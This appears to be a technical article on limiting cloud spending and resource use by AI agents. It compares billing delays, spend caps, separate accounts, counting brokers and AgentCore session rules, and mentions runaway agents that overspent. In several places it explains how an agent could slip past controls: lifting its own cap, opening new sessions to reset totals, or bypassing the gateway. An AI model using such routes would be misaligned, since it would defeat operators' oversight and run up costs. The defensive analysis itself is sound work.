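A cost can take up to 24 hours to appear in AWS's billing data, according to InfoQ, and AWS Budgets relies on that data. AWS updates the Budgets figures up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours after the previous update. If a cost takes the full 24 hours to appear and just misses an update, the operator may not learn of it until 36 hours after the agent incurred it.

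Setting a daily budget doesn't make alerts arrive any faster. AWS checks the budget once a day against the previous day's total, because its billing data refreshes only three times a day, too rarely to catch overspending on the same day. If an agent starts spending at 1 a.m. on Tuesday, the alert can't come before Wednesday.

Billing can be faster than this. Huawei Cloud's *How Often Is a Budget Updated?* (2024) reports that the company updates costs in nearly real time and budgets once an hour. With an hour's delay, the 768-processor agent would exceed its cap by about $35.

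### Alerts from the audit log

An operator can also watch for the call that creates a resource instead of waiting for the charge. CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, records who made each call, what they asked for and how AWS responded. InfoQ recommends setting up alerts before giving an agent its first credential, to cover calls that start machines, run AI models or create CloudFormation stacks.

AWS CloudTrail typically delivers a log event up to 15 minutes after the API call, according to AWS's *Amazon CloudTrail FAQs*. The security company Tracebit quotes AWS documentation from March 2023 that gives an average of about five minutes, which AWS does not guarantee. Tracebit's own software processes an event within seconds of receiving it, so most of the wait is for AWS to deliver the log.

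| Information | Documented delay |
| --- | --- |
| AWS audit log | About 5 minutes on average, typically within 15 |
| Huawei Cloud budgets | Updated hourly |
| AWS Budgets | 8 to 12 hours between updates |
| AWS billing data | Up to 24 hours |
| Google Cloud billing reports | Usually within a day, sometimes longer |

At the earlier price of $0.045 per processor-hour, a 48-processor machine costs $2.16 an hour. If an alert arrives after 15 minutes, the machine has already cost 54 cents. The log doesn't contain the price, but a program can look it up using the machine type in the request.

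The log is less useful for charges that build up after the call. A machine can send data to the internet without calling AWS's interface again, so its traffic bill can grow without a new log entry. An alert does not stop anything by itself. If the agent's job is to start machines, the operator also has to decide which calls are unusual enough to investigate.

Some attacks end before even an audit-log alert can arrive. Business Standard (2026) describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which someone with a stolen cloud identity sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes. An alert five minutes later would have come after all the requests had been sent. But the account had at first blocked the attacker from using the models, and the attacker had to obtain more permissions. An alert on that earlier activity would have given the defenders more time.

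### Two bills at different speeds

The agency whose stolen keys cost it $14,000 in a day lost an average of $583 an hour. At that rate, the charges would have passed its normal monthly bill in about a minute and a half. The agency found out about the charges from its credit card. A practitioner cited by InfoQ pointed out that an automatic budget action could have taken effect after the attackers had spent the whole $14,000.

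The accounting agent that got stuck on a corrupted record spent money much faster. It belonged to a global financial-services company and could read and write the company's internal billing databases. Its 15,000 calls cost about $3.33 each and disrupted live transactions. Churchill traces this case to Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a September report that also draws on Google's threat researchers. He learned of it from Pogorelec's article about the report on the news site Help Net Security, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026).

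The agent ran for less than an hour, so it was spending at least $50,000 an hour. The table shows how much spending would accumulate over different delays at that rate, the agency's rate and the 768-processor agent's rate.

| Time until spending stops | 768 processors | Stolen Bedrock keys | Accounting agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | $2.88 | $49 | $4,167 |
| 15 minutes | $8.64 | $146 | $12,500 |
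| 8 hours | $276.48 | $4,667 | $400,000 |
| 24 hours | $829.44 | $14,000 | $1,200,000 |

The $400,000 and $1.2 million figures apply only if the agent could have kept spending at the same speed, which a rate limit might have prevented. In the real case, a budget check eight hours after the spending began would have come more than seven hours after the agent had spent the $50,000.

Few known cases run up charges this fast. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Mandiant and Google have seen stolen model access cost companies more than $100,000 in a day. A bill of $100,000 a day averages $4,167 an hour, about a twelfth of the accounting agent's rate, but an eight-hour delay would still cost about $33,000.

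### Google Cloud's spend caps

Google Cloud's spend caps, introduced in July 2026, avoid much of the billing delay by using estimated costs. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, writes that caps on AI services take effect within minutes after spending reaches the limit. Requests already in progress still finish, and Google Cloud charges the customer for anything over the cap. Nambi suggests setting the cap slightly below the most the customer can afford. For an agent that spends as fast as the accounting agent, a five-minute delay would require a margin of more than $4,000.

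Virtual machines are still not eligible, though Google Cloud plans to add more services. For now, only quotas restrict an agent that can start virtual machines.

Each cap covers one service in one project, so a company that wants to cap all four eligible services in three projects needs 12 caps. If each cap is set at $500 a month, they total $6,000 a month. Google Cloud doesn't offer a cap for a folder or a whole organization. If an agent can create a project and arrange billing for it, the new project has no cap until someone sets one.

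The monthly reset also lets an agent that reaches a $500 cap on 31 October spend another $500 on 1 November. According to Google Cloud's more detailed documentation, the block ends automatically at the start of the next month, although Nambi describes it as lasting until someone lifts it.

Someone can also lift a cap early to get a service working again. The cap then stays off for the rest of the month unless they raise the amount, so lifting it on the 5th to fix an urgent problem may leave the agent without a cap for more than three weeks. An agent with the permission `billing.resourcebudgets.configureSpendCap` could lift its own cap. Moving the project to a different billing account removes its caps.

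### Shutting down a whole project

Google Cloud customers can limit spending on virtual machines by disabling billing for the project that contains them. This stops every Google Cloud service in the project, including free ones. Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* explains how to automate it:

1. The operator creates a budget for the project.
2. Google Cloud sends budget notifications to a small program.
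3. The program compares the reported cost with the budget.
4. If the cost is higher, the program disconnects the project from its billing account.

The program depends on the ordinary budget notifications, which arrive late, so Google Cloud doesn't guarantee that the bill will stay within the budget. A customer with a fixed amount of money has to set the budget below that amount to allow for the delay. Someone has to turn billing back on by hand to restart the project.

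The shutdown program also needs a powerful credential. Google Cloud's sample script makes the program's service account an administrator of the billing account and runs the program in the same project it is meant to shut down. If an agent working in that project can attach any of the project's service accounts to a machine, it could attach this one and gain control over billing, including the power to interfere with the shutdown. Running the program in a separate project, where the agent has no permissions, avoids this.

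### AWS has no account-wide cap

AWS doesn't offer a hard spending limit for an account, according to *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit*, published by the consultancy Convective on 4 December 2026. The closest alternative is a budget action, which AWS can take automatically or after a person approves it. The action can restrict what a user or role may do, restrict a whole account through a service control policy, or stop particular virtual machines and databases.

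A policy that forbids new machines doesn't stop the ones already running. If it took effect 24 hours after the 768-processor agent had filled its quotas, the machines would already have cost $829.44 and would keep costing that much every day. Companies often manage budgets from a central account, and an action set up there can apply a policy to the agent's account but can't stop its machines.

Stopping machines doesn't help if a scaling group replaces them, so AWS advises adding a second action that removes permissions from the role the group uses.

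AWS also publishes a free tool, Budget Controls for AWS, that stops or deletes machines and some databases when spending passes a limit. It acts only on resources with a particular tag, a label the customer attaches. If the agent creates a machine without the tag, the tool leaves it running. Storage, network traffic and services that the tool doesn't support can also keep costing money.

### Dollar limits on model use

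In April 2026, AWS announced that customers of Bedrock, its AI model service, could see how much of their Bedrock bill came from each IAM user or role (*Amazon Bedrock now supports cost allocation by IAM user and role*). This helps an operator identify which agent spent the money, but it doesn't block any spending.

Ross Kelly reported in *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (1 December 2026) that administrators could now use Amazon Bedrock Gateway to set dollar limits for users and groups, choose which models each group may use, and block spending once it reaches the limit. If an administrator has to apply that block by hand, the limit is no better than an alert when nobody is at work, and spending can continue past it.

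The limits cover only model use, so they would not stop an agent from starting 98 virtual machines. An operator also has to make sure the agent can't call Bedrock directly, because a gateway can count only the requests that pass through it.

A spending limit on each account may not stop an attacker who can create new accounts. Sugue describes an attacker who repeatedly created and deleted short-lived service accounts while watching the attack's cost on the victim's billing page. If each new account had its own $100 limit, 50 of them could spend $5,000. A shared limit for a group of accounts would prevent this if new accounts joined the group automatically.

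Some companies calculate model spending themselves instead of waiting for the bill. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Tokenomics at scale* describes a system built by Jamf, which makes software for managing Apple devices. Bedrock logs how many tokens each engineer uses, and Jamf's system multiplies those counts by the published prices to calculate the engineer's spending for the day. Every 15 minutes, another program compares the total with the engineer's limit. An attacker spending at the same rate as in the case of the stolen Bedrock keys could spend about $146 between checks, plus whatever they spent before the logs arrived.

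Churchill recommends checking the limit before each paid call, so the agent stops before it spends more. If the accounting agent had stopped after 200 calls, it would have run for about 48 seconds and cost $667. AWS now offers such a check in AgentCore. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* explains that a policy can add up an agent's spending during a session and refuse the next purchase once the budget is used up. The check runs outside the agent's code, so the agent can't change it. But the total covers only one session, so an agent that runs in ten sessions could spend ten times the budget.

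Checking in advance works best when each purchase has a known price. A virtual machine's cost depends on how long it runs, which nobody knows when the agent requests it, so the operator can set a maximum running time. If something outside the agent always deletes its 48-processor machine after eight hours, the processors can cost at most $17.28, and the policy can subtract that amount from the budget before the machine starts. Storage and network traffic would need their own limits.

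### When a shutdown harms production

Automatic shutdown can stop something the company needs. Google Cloud's sample code for disabling billing includes a warning about outages, and one version only simulates the shutdown until the operator changes a setting. Convective sets automatic actions for test accounts but requires a person's approval for production, because shutting down production in response to a cost alert would itself cause an outage.

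False alarms are likely because spending can rise for good reasons, such as a successful sale on the company's website. Google Cloud's spend caps can also trigger early, because they rely on estimates that ignore discounts. A customer with a 30% discount and a $1,000 cap would lose the service when its real bill reached $700. After someone lifts the cap, the service can take up to an hour to return to normal.

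Whether to wait for a person depends on the cost of each choice. Suppose a shutdown costs the company *K* dollars, a person would take *d* hours to respond, and a fraction *p* of alerts come from a real runaway agent spending *R* dollars an hour. If the person can stop the agent without affecting anything else, automatic shutdown is cheaper on average when

*p* × *R* × *d* > *K*.

At the rate of spending on the stolen Bedrock keys, an eight-hour wait overnight costs $4,667. If a shutdown costs $1,000, automating it is worthwhile when more than about 21% of alerts are real. If the shutdown costs $20,000, waiting is always cheaper. At the accounting agent's rate of spending, the same wait costs $400,000, so automating even a $20,000 shutdown is worthwhile when more than 5% of alerts are real.

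The operator can also make *K* smaller by giving the agent its own account or project, as Convective and InfoQ recommend. Shutting down that account or project interrupts the agent's work but leaves the company's website running.

An agent is harder to separate from production when its job is to change production data, as the accounting agent's was. The company could still bill the agent's model calls to a separate project with a spend cap, so that reaching the cap would stop the agent without shutting down the database. The agent might stop halfway through a correction, so the database would need a way to undo unfinished changes.

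## Ways to match quotas to credentials

An operator can make a quota and a credential cover the same agent by narrowing the credential, giving the agent its own quota, or adding a service that keeps a separate count for each agent. These remedies can be compared using one example, in which an agent has to test software on cloud machines and its operator wants to allow at most 8 virtual processors at once, for 2 hours, at a total cost of no more than $20.

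A remedy can enforce the processor limit perfectly and still fail to enforce the money limit, because processors use up little of the money. At the earlier price of $0.045 per processor-hour, 8 processors cost $0.72 for 2 hours, or $0.92 on the more expensive machines with local disks. That leaves about $19 for everything else. At apenwarr's 2013 price of about 7 cents per gigabyte, $19 pays for about 271 GB of outbound traffic, which one machine with a 12.5 Gbps connection could send in about three minutes.

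To prevent this, the operator can send all outbound traffic through a gateway that passes at most 250 Mbps and that the agent can't reconfigure. The machines could then send at most 225 GB in 2 hours, which would cost $15.75. Processors add $0.92, for a total of $16.67, which leaves $3.33 for disks and other small charges. Every remedy that lets the agent run machines needs a similar traffic limit.

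### Withholding or narrowing the credential

The operator could withhold cloud credentials from the agent entirely. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes such a sandbox. The sandbox has no network access until the operator lists the domains the agent may contact, and even then it has no general credentials for the operator's project. Google's command-line tool for managing cloud resources comes installed but cannot authenticate without credentials. If the operator attaches a storage folder, the sandbox receives a token that works only for that folder.

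With no other route to the provider, the agent can't start any cloud machines, so it stays within all three limits but can't do the job. The operator also has to check the other tools, because an MCP server may have permission to start machines. Google Cloud lets an operator connect one by supplying its access token. The sandbox sends that token only to the server's address, which protects the token but doesn't restrict what the server does. A token that allows writing to one folder also doesn't limit how much data the agent stores there.

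A credential for a single existing machine would be enough for some versions of the job. The operator creates one 8-processor machine, leaves it stopped, and gives the agent a credential that can only start and stop that machine. The agent can't create a second machine, so no service has to count what it creates.

To enforce the 2-hour limit, the operator can have the credential expire after 2 hours and a timer stop the machine a minute later. If the timer ran first, the agent could start the machine again. This arrangement takes little work to run, but someone has to create a machine for every job, and an agent that discovers it needs four small machines instead of one large one cannot create them.

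### Hiding the credential

An operator who wants the agent to create its own machines may prefer to hide the key behind a proxy like the one described earlier. Cloudflare, which rents out sandboxes for agents, calls this credential injection. In its sample code, the proxy adds a token to each request bound for one host, an internal code-hosting service, and forwards it. The proxy doesn't check what the request would do, so the agent can do anything the token allows.

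If a proxy adds the credential, the same calls still succeed, so the effective resource boundary stays the same. The boundary shrinks only if the proxy also refuses some of those calls. The table compares the three arrangements for a credential that can start any machine, in an account with plenty of quota.

| Request | Agent holds the key | Proxy adds the key | Proxy adds the key and checks type and region |
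| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One 8-processor machine | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| One 48-processor machine | Succeeds | Succeeds | Refused |
| A machine in another region | Succeeds | Succeeds | Refused |
| A second 8-processor machine | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The checking proxy still allows the second 8-processor machine because it evaluates each request separately. It would need a record of earlier requests to refuse the second machine.

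An agent may be able to use a large quota through a key it cannot see. Cloudflare, for example, lets customers on its standard plan run 15,000 of its smallest sandboxes at once. If the proxy added a token that could start these sandboxes to the agent's requests, the agent could fill that quota without ever seeing the token.

One advantage of injection for controlling resources is that the agent can't copy the key to a machine it has started, so the operator can block all further calls made with that key by closing the proxy. This doesn't stop machines that are already running.

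### A separate account for each agent

If an AWS account contains only one agent's work, the account's quota becomes that agent's quota. For this job, the operator creates an account and asks AWS to raise the quota for Standard machines in Frankfurt from the default of 5 processors to 8.

The new account also has quotas in every other region, so the operator needs rules that the agent can't change. The table assumes that the credential works in twenty regions, the default On-Demand and Spot quotas are 5 processors each, and the agent can use only the Standard families.

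| Rules on the account | Processors the agent can use |
| --- | --- |
| None | 203 |
| Frankfurt only | 13 |
| Frankfurt only, no Spot machines | 8 |

The operator should also deny the agent access to other services that run code, and permission to submit quota requests, make long-term purchases or attach roles. A rule on machine types can exclude expensive types and the small machines that have more bandwidth per processor, as in the earlier traffic example, though the 8-processor limit can be enforced without it.

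A separate account makes cleanup easier. After 2 hours, a program running in another account can delete everything in this one, including resources that the agent left behind or never tagged. If the program fails, 8 processors left running at a total of $0.36 an hour take about 55 hours to cost $20. An AWS budget alert that arrives 36 hours late would still come in time, although it could come far too late without the traffic limit.

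The usual objection is that a company would need too many accounts. Suppose 200 agents each do ten such jobs a day. A new account for every job would mean 2,000 a day, but the company can reuse them. If each job occupies an account for 3 hours, including an hour for cleaning, the average number in use is

2,000 × 3 ÷ 24 = 250 accounts,

with some more for busy periods. Before reusing an account, the company has to confirm that the last agent left nothing behind. A forgotten disk only costs money, but a forgotten key or role could let one agent use the next agent's quota.

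AWS doesn't charge for the accounts themselves, but the operator has to maintain the shared rules, the networks and the cleaning program. The operator also has to check each account's quota before a job, because AWS sometimes raises quotas automatically.

If the tests can run in containers, a Kubernetes namespace with a quota of 8 processors does much the same with less work. An administrator can create one in seconds without a request to the cloud provider. This works only if the agent can't create other namespaces or edit the quota.

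### A broker that counts

Several agents can share an account if a broker keeps a separate total for each one. The agents themselves have no permission to create resources. They send requests to the broker, which holds the credential. Zhu and Wang's broker inspects what each new resource can do; a broker for this job can be simpler, because it mainly has to count:

1. Reserve: in one indivisible step, the broker checks that the agent's total would stay within 8 processors and adds the new request to the total. If the request doesn't fit, the broker refuses it.
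2. Create: the broker asks the provider for the machine, using a unique key for this request. If it has to repeat the request, it uses the same key.
3. Tag: the creation request includes a label with the agent's name and the key, which the agent can't edit.
4. Set an expiry: the broker records when the machine must be gone.
5. Delete and confirm: at the expiry time, or earlier if the agent asks, the broker deletes the machine and checks with the provider until the machine and its disks no longer exist.
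6. Release: only then does the broker subtract the machine's processors from the agent's total.

The order of the steps is what makes the limit hold. Every machine has a reservation from before its creation until after its deletion, so

processors in use ≤ processors reserved ≤ 8.

The next table follows one agent through two simultaneous requests, a lost reply and a failed deletion.

| Event | Reserved | In use |
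| --- | --- | --- |
| Two requests for 8 processors arrive together | 0 | 0 |
| The broker reserves 8 for one and refuses the other | 8 | 0 |
| AWS starts the machine, but its reply gets lost | 8 | 8 |
| The broker repeats the request with the same key, and AWS returns the same machine | 8 | 8 |
| The agent asks to replace the machine, but the deletion fails | 8 | 8 |
| The broker refuses to start the replacement | 8 | 8 |
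| A second deletion works, and AWS confirms it | 8 | 0 |
| The broker releases the reservation | 0 | 0 |
| The broker reserves 8 again and starts the replacement | 8 | 8 |

If the broker checked the total in one step and updated it in another, it could read a total of zero for both requests at the start of this sequence and approve both, giving the agent 16 processors. Without the key, the repeated request could start a second machine that the broker had no record of. If the broker released the reservation when it sent the deletion request, rather than when AWS confirmed the deletion, the old machine and its replacement could run at the same time.

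The key works only for repeats that the broker sends. An agent can also repeat an action by making a new request, as the DN42 agent did when it applied its template again and duplicated its stack. Each new request needs its own reservation, so the agent can create duplicates only until it reaches the limit.

The broker needs to count money separately from processors, because deleting a machine frees its 8 processors but doesn't recover the money already spent. At the higher price, the broker would reserve $0.92 for a machine that may run for 2 hours. If the agent deletes it after one hour, the broker returns $0.46 to the budget and records the rest as spent.

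If deletion fails, the machine can still run past the 2-hour limit. The broker can keep retrying, alert a person and block the machine's network access until the deletion succeeds. With its network access blocked, the machine costs at most $0.46 an hour, so the $3.33 left in the budget covers about seven hours of delay if the other charges are small. If the machine kept sending data at 250 Mbps, the $3.33 would last about 24 minutes.

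### When the broker fails

A broker can be a single point of failure, since no agent can create anything while it is down. The prototype in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026), which checks agents' changes to cloud systems, runs three copies of each online component in three separate zones. A counting broker could do the same, but its copies would have to share one record of reservations. Three copies with separate records could each allow 8 processors, for a total of 24.

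An outage is more dangerous when machines are already running, because the broker is supposed to delete them. A separate program should therefore read the tags and delete anything that has expired, even when the broker is not accepting requests. After a restart, the broker can compare its record with the provider's list of machines. If a reservation has no matching machine, the broker should resend the original request with the same key or confirm that no request is still in progress before releasing the reservation.

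The broker's credential is also more powerful than any one agent's, and an attacker who took over the broker could ignore its counts. The operator can limit the damage by keeping the broker's machines in an account with its own quota. With ten agents and a quota of 80 processors, a compromised broker could start at most 80 processors instead of thousands.

Writing the broker is a moderate amount of work. In He and Yu's system, the broker that issues credentials takes up 900 of about 4,500 lines of code. It doesn't keep a total for each agent, so a broker that does would also need a database that can check and update a total in one step. Maintaining the broker is more work than writing it, because each kind of resource needs separate code. The broker should refuse any kind of resource it has no code to count.

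The broker also doesn't cover resources the agent can create without it. In the earlier build-service example, the agent needed only permission to submit code. The operator can route build jobs through the broker, give the build service its own limit for each user, or withhold that permission. As with Zhu and Wang's broker, new machines must not have roles that can create more machines.

### Can AgentCore Policy keep a total?

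AWS sells a service that resembles part of this broker. AgentCore Gateway passes an agent's requests on to tools, models and other agents, and a service called Policy first checks the requests against rules. AWSInsider's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy Reaches General Availability* (2026) reported Policy's full release in March.

At first, Policy's rules could not count, for the same reason as the AWS policies described earlier. They were written in Cedar, AWS's permissions language, which evaluates one request at a time, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026).

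The session budgets described earlier rely on AgentCore rules that AWS added in August 2026, which can refer to an agent's earlier calls. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, these rules can count matching calls, or add up a number from them, over up to 24 hours. In an example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, a rule adds up an agent's money transfers over five minutes and refuses the one that would bring the total to 3,000.

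For the 8-processor job, the operator could put a tool behind the gateway that creates test machines and takes the number of processors as an input. A rule would add up that input over the last 24 hours, including the current request, and refuse any request that took the total above 8. AWS's transfer rule also refuses a total equal to its limit. A processor rule written that way with a limit of 8 would refuse a second 4-processor machine.

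The rule also has to add up requests rather than responses. InfoQ retells an AWS example in which three $2,000 transfers arrive at once under a $5,000 limit. Because none has finished, a rule that adds up responses gets a total of zero and allows all three, while a rule that adds up requests blocks the third. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) adds that the service handles only one authorization request at a time in each session, so two simultaneous requests in a session can't both pass based on the same total.

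The total differs from the broker's in several ways, because it records what the agent has asked for and not what exists:

| Event | Counting broker | Total in an AgentCore rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent deletes a machine | Total falls after confirmation | Total stays the same |
| The provider has no capacity | Broker can release the reservation | Request still counts |
| The agent repeats a request after a lost reply | Broker can return the same machine if the agent reuses its key | Request counts twice |
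| A machine runs for more than 24 hours | Machine still counts | Request no longer counts |

Most of these differences make the rule stricter than the operator intended. For example, an agent that replaces a faulty machine would have used its whole allowance. But the 24-hour period can make the rule too loose, because the agent can add another 8 processors each day if nothing deletes the machines. So the operator still needs a program that deletes machines after 2 hours.

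### A new session starts from zero

Each total covers only one session, so an agent that can choose its own session identifier could start three sessions and get 24 processors in total. AWS warns that such a limit "is not a security control against a determined caller".

An operator can close this gap by having software other than the agent choose the identifier. The identifier is an ordinary header on each request, so a proxy like Cloudflare's could set it to one fixed value for the whole job when it adds the credential. This works only if the agent has no other way to reach the gateway. A session also depends on the user's identity, so two users still have separate totals even if their requests carry the same identifier.

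Adding or updating a temporal rule also ends active sessions. AWS documents that the next request in an old session fails and that a new session starts with an empty history. The machines from the old session keep running, so an operator who tightens a limit halfway through a job may let the agent start another 8 processors unless the operator deletes the old machines first.

The earlier agent in AgentCore Runtime could bypass the gateway by using its role to call EC2 directly, so this remedy works only if the tool has permission to start machines and the agent's role does not. AWS also applies these rules only when the gateway and its targets are in the same account and region. A company with a central gateway and a separate account for each agent would have to allow for this restriction.

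Running costs are low if the company already uses the gateway, since AWS includes temporal rules in its existing price for each request it checks. A company could instead build its own service around Dogwood, the open-source language these rules are written in. But InfoQ reports that AWS offers the published software for testing, not production, and that a production service would need trusted timestamps and a lasting record of events.

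The gateway can also limit how many requests each user sends, how many model tokens they use and how many connections they hold open, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub. These limits apply per second or per minute, so they slow the creation of machines without capping the total. At one request a minute, an agent could ask for 8 processors 120 times in 2 hours, or 960 processors in all. A token limit is more useful. If a model costs $15 per million tokens, a limit of about 11,000 tokens a minute keeps 2 hours of use below $20.

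### What Greenlight adds

AWS announced Greenlight, a service for writing and checking rules for AI agents, on 1 December 2026. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that a language model drafts rules from a company's documents and records of past calls. Greenlight then checks the rules for conflicts and unintended routes to resources using automated reasoning, which applies mathematical logic to all the cases a rule covers. After a team approves the rules, Greenlight deploys them to AgentCore Gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents.

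CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a Chinese trade-news report, quotes the analyst Frank Dickson as saying that Greenlight searches every order in which an agent could call its tools and that its rules can depend on earlier steps. That would fill a gap in Dogwood, since InfoQ reported in August that AWS's tools for analysing Cedar rules don't work on rules about past calls. Greenlight's rules can presumably use the gateway's totals, but then their counts would also restart from zero in each session.

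Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, quotes an AWS director who promises "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement". For the 8-processor job, that promise covers the number the agent gives the tool. If a bug makes the tool start a 48-processor machine when asked for 4, the rule still counts 4. Dickson similarly says in the CBINEWS report that the analysis assumes tools did what they reported. The analysis also covers only the gateway the operator names and doesn't confirm that the agent can't reach another one.

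A service can also correctly enforce a rule that counts the wrong thing. AWS published an example rule meant to limit an agent's trades to $60,000, but the rule adds up a cost field from requests to look up market prices, not from trades. As printed, it could let an agent trade far more than $60,000. Wheatley (2026) writes in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that companies will have to test each rule only once. That test should include a request that ought to fail, such as one for a ninth processor.

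Greenlight helps block routes around the gateway because it denies network destinations by default. If the agent's sandbox enforces that rule, the agent can't call EC2 directly unless someone has approved the address. The service is still in preview, and KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) found no price for it in the launch announcements.

### Credentials with numerical limits

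Ideally, the credential itself would state the limit, for example 8 processors at once, 16 processor-hours and $20, which most cloud credentials can't do.

He and Yu propose deriving an agent's credential from an approved request instead of from its standing role. The agent proposes a change, and the system writes a structured record listing the relevant facts, the policies that apply, the risk and the most authority an approval could grant. Several evaluators review the record independently. The prototype has seven, in five classes such as policy checks and simulations. A low-risk change needs three approvals from at least two classes, and a high-risk one needs four from at least three.

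If enough evaluators approve, a broker issues a short-lived credential limited to certain actions, resources and times. It can also carry obligations, which are conditions the broker checks just before the call. In the main example, the credential allows an agent to delete one specific machine, within five minutes, and only if the machine is no longer receiving traffic.

These limits work well for deletion because using the credential twice does no further harm, but each use of a creation credential makes another machine. A credential that lets an agent start 8-processor machines for five minutes would allow 300 machines, or 2,400 processors, at one request a second if the quota permitted it. The proposal's four limits don't include one on quantity. He and Yu's broker checks every call, so it could refuse the second one, but only if it recorded that the credential had been used. It would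 also have to enforce the five-minute limit itself, because AWS's temporary role credentials last at least 15 minutes.

The evaluators could check how many processors the agent already has, but two requests reviewed at the same moment would rely on the same count. If that count was zero, the evaluators could approve both, so the system would still need the indivisible reservation step. The tests by He and Yu covered deletions, configuration changes and emergency access, so they don't show how well the design limits creation.

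A resource-bounded contract would add the missing quantities. It would be a signed statement of the task, the amounts the agent may use and the deadline. But writing "8 processors" into a credential doesn't enforce that limit, because an agent could present the same credential twice or give copies to two helpers. Some service has to record how many of the 8 processors are in use. KeyKOS kept that record in its kernel, and a cloud provider or broker would have to keep it here.

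The contract also needs a rule for helpers, the agents that another agent starts. An agent with 8 processors could give 5 to one helper and 3 to another. Together they then can't use more than 8, but an idle helper wastes its share. The helpers could also draw on a common total of 8, like programs under one KeyKOS meter. That wastes less, but one helper can take all 8 before the other starts.

The Bedrock Gateway described earlier sets limits of this kind for model use. KBY Technologies reports that the gateway, still in an invitation-only preview, can also apply a dollar limit to a single role and that, once the limit is reached, it stops further requests before they reach a model. If the test job also calls models, the operator could limit its role to $3, within the $3.33 left over. This works only if each agent has its own role and cannot raise the limit.

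AWS also announced IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent its own identity. This would make it easier to set limits for each agent. But if each of the 826 child tasks in Cross's example had its own $3 limit, together they could spend up to $2,478 unless they also shared a limit.

### The remedies on the 8-processor job

The table shows how each remedy handles the job's three limits. The entries for money assume that the operator has also limited network traffic.

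| Remedy | 8 processors at once | 2 hours | $20 | Main running cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No credential | Yes, but the job can't run | Yes | Yes | None |
| Credential for one existing machine | Yes | With a timer | Yes, if the timer works | Creating a machine for each job |
| Injection proxy alone | No | No | No | Running the proxy |
| Separate account with rules | Yes, while the quota stays at 8 | With a cleaning program | Yes, if other services are off | Managing a pool of accounts |
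| Counting broker | Yes | Yes, unless a deletion fails | Yes, for items it can price | Maintaining code for each resource |
| Total in an AgentCore rule | Yes, within one session | With a cleaning program | Only for costs given as inputs | Fixing session identifiers, and request fees |
| Short-lived credential from an approved request | Only if a broker counts | Limits calls, not machines | No | Evaluators and a broker |

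For one agent that does this job occasionally, a separate account is the most reliable choice. AWS already enforces the quota, so the operator only has to write a few rules and a cleanup program. If hundreds of agents run short jobs that need different limits, a broker makes more sense, preferably in an account whose quota limits the damage if the broker fails. A company that already sends its agents' calls through AgentCore Gateway could start with a session total, as long as its own software sets the session identifier.

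Tight limits can also stop useful work. To replace an 8-processor machine without interrupting its tests, an agent needs 16 processors for a few minutes. With a limit of 8, it has to delete the old machine and wait for confirmation before creating the new one.

In this job, the operator can afford a higher processor limit. Even if the agent used 16 processors for the full 2 hours on the more expensive machines, they would cost $1.85, bringing the total to $17.60 with the same traffic limit. Doubling the traffic limit instead could add $15.75 and exceed the budget.

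The operator can also test a limit against past jobs before enforcing it. Pogorelec reports that Greenlight shows which recorded calls a proposed rule would block, and AWS lets customers run a temporal rule in a mode that only logs its decisions. If one in ten past jobs needed more than 8 processors, the operator can raise the limit for all jobs or have a person approve the extra machines. When a broker refuses a request, it can tell the agent how much of its allowance is left, so the agent can ask for a smaller machine or delete one it no longer needs.
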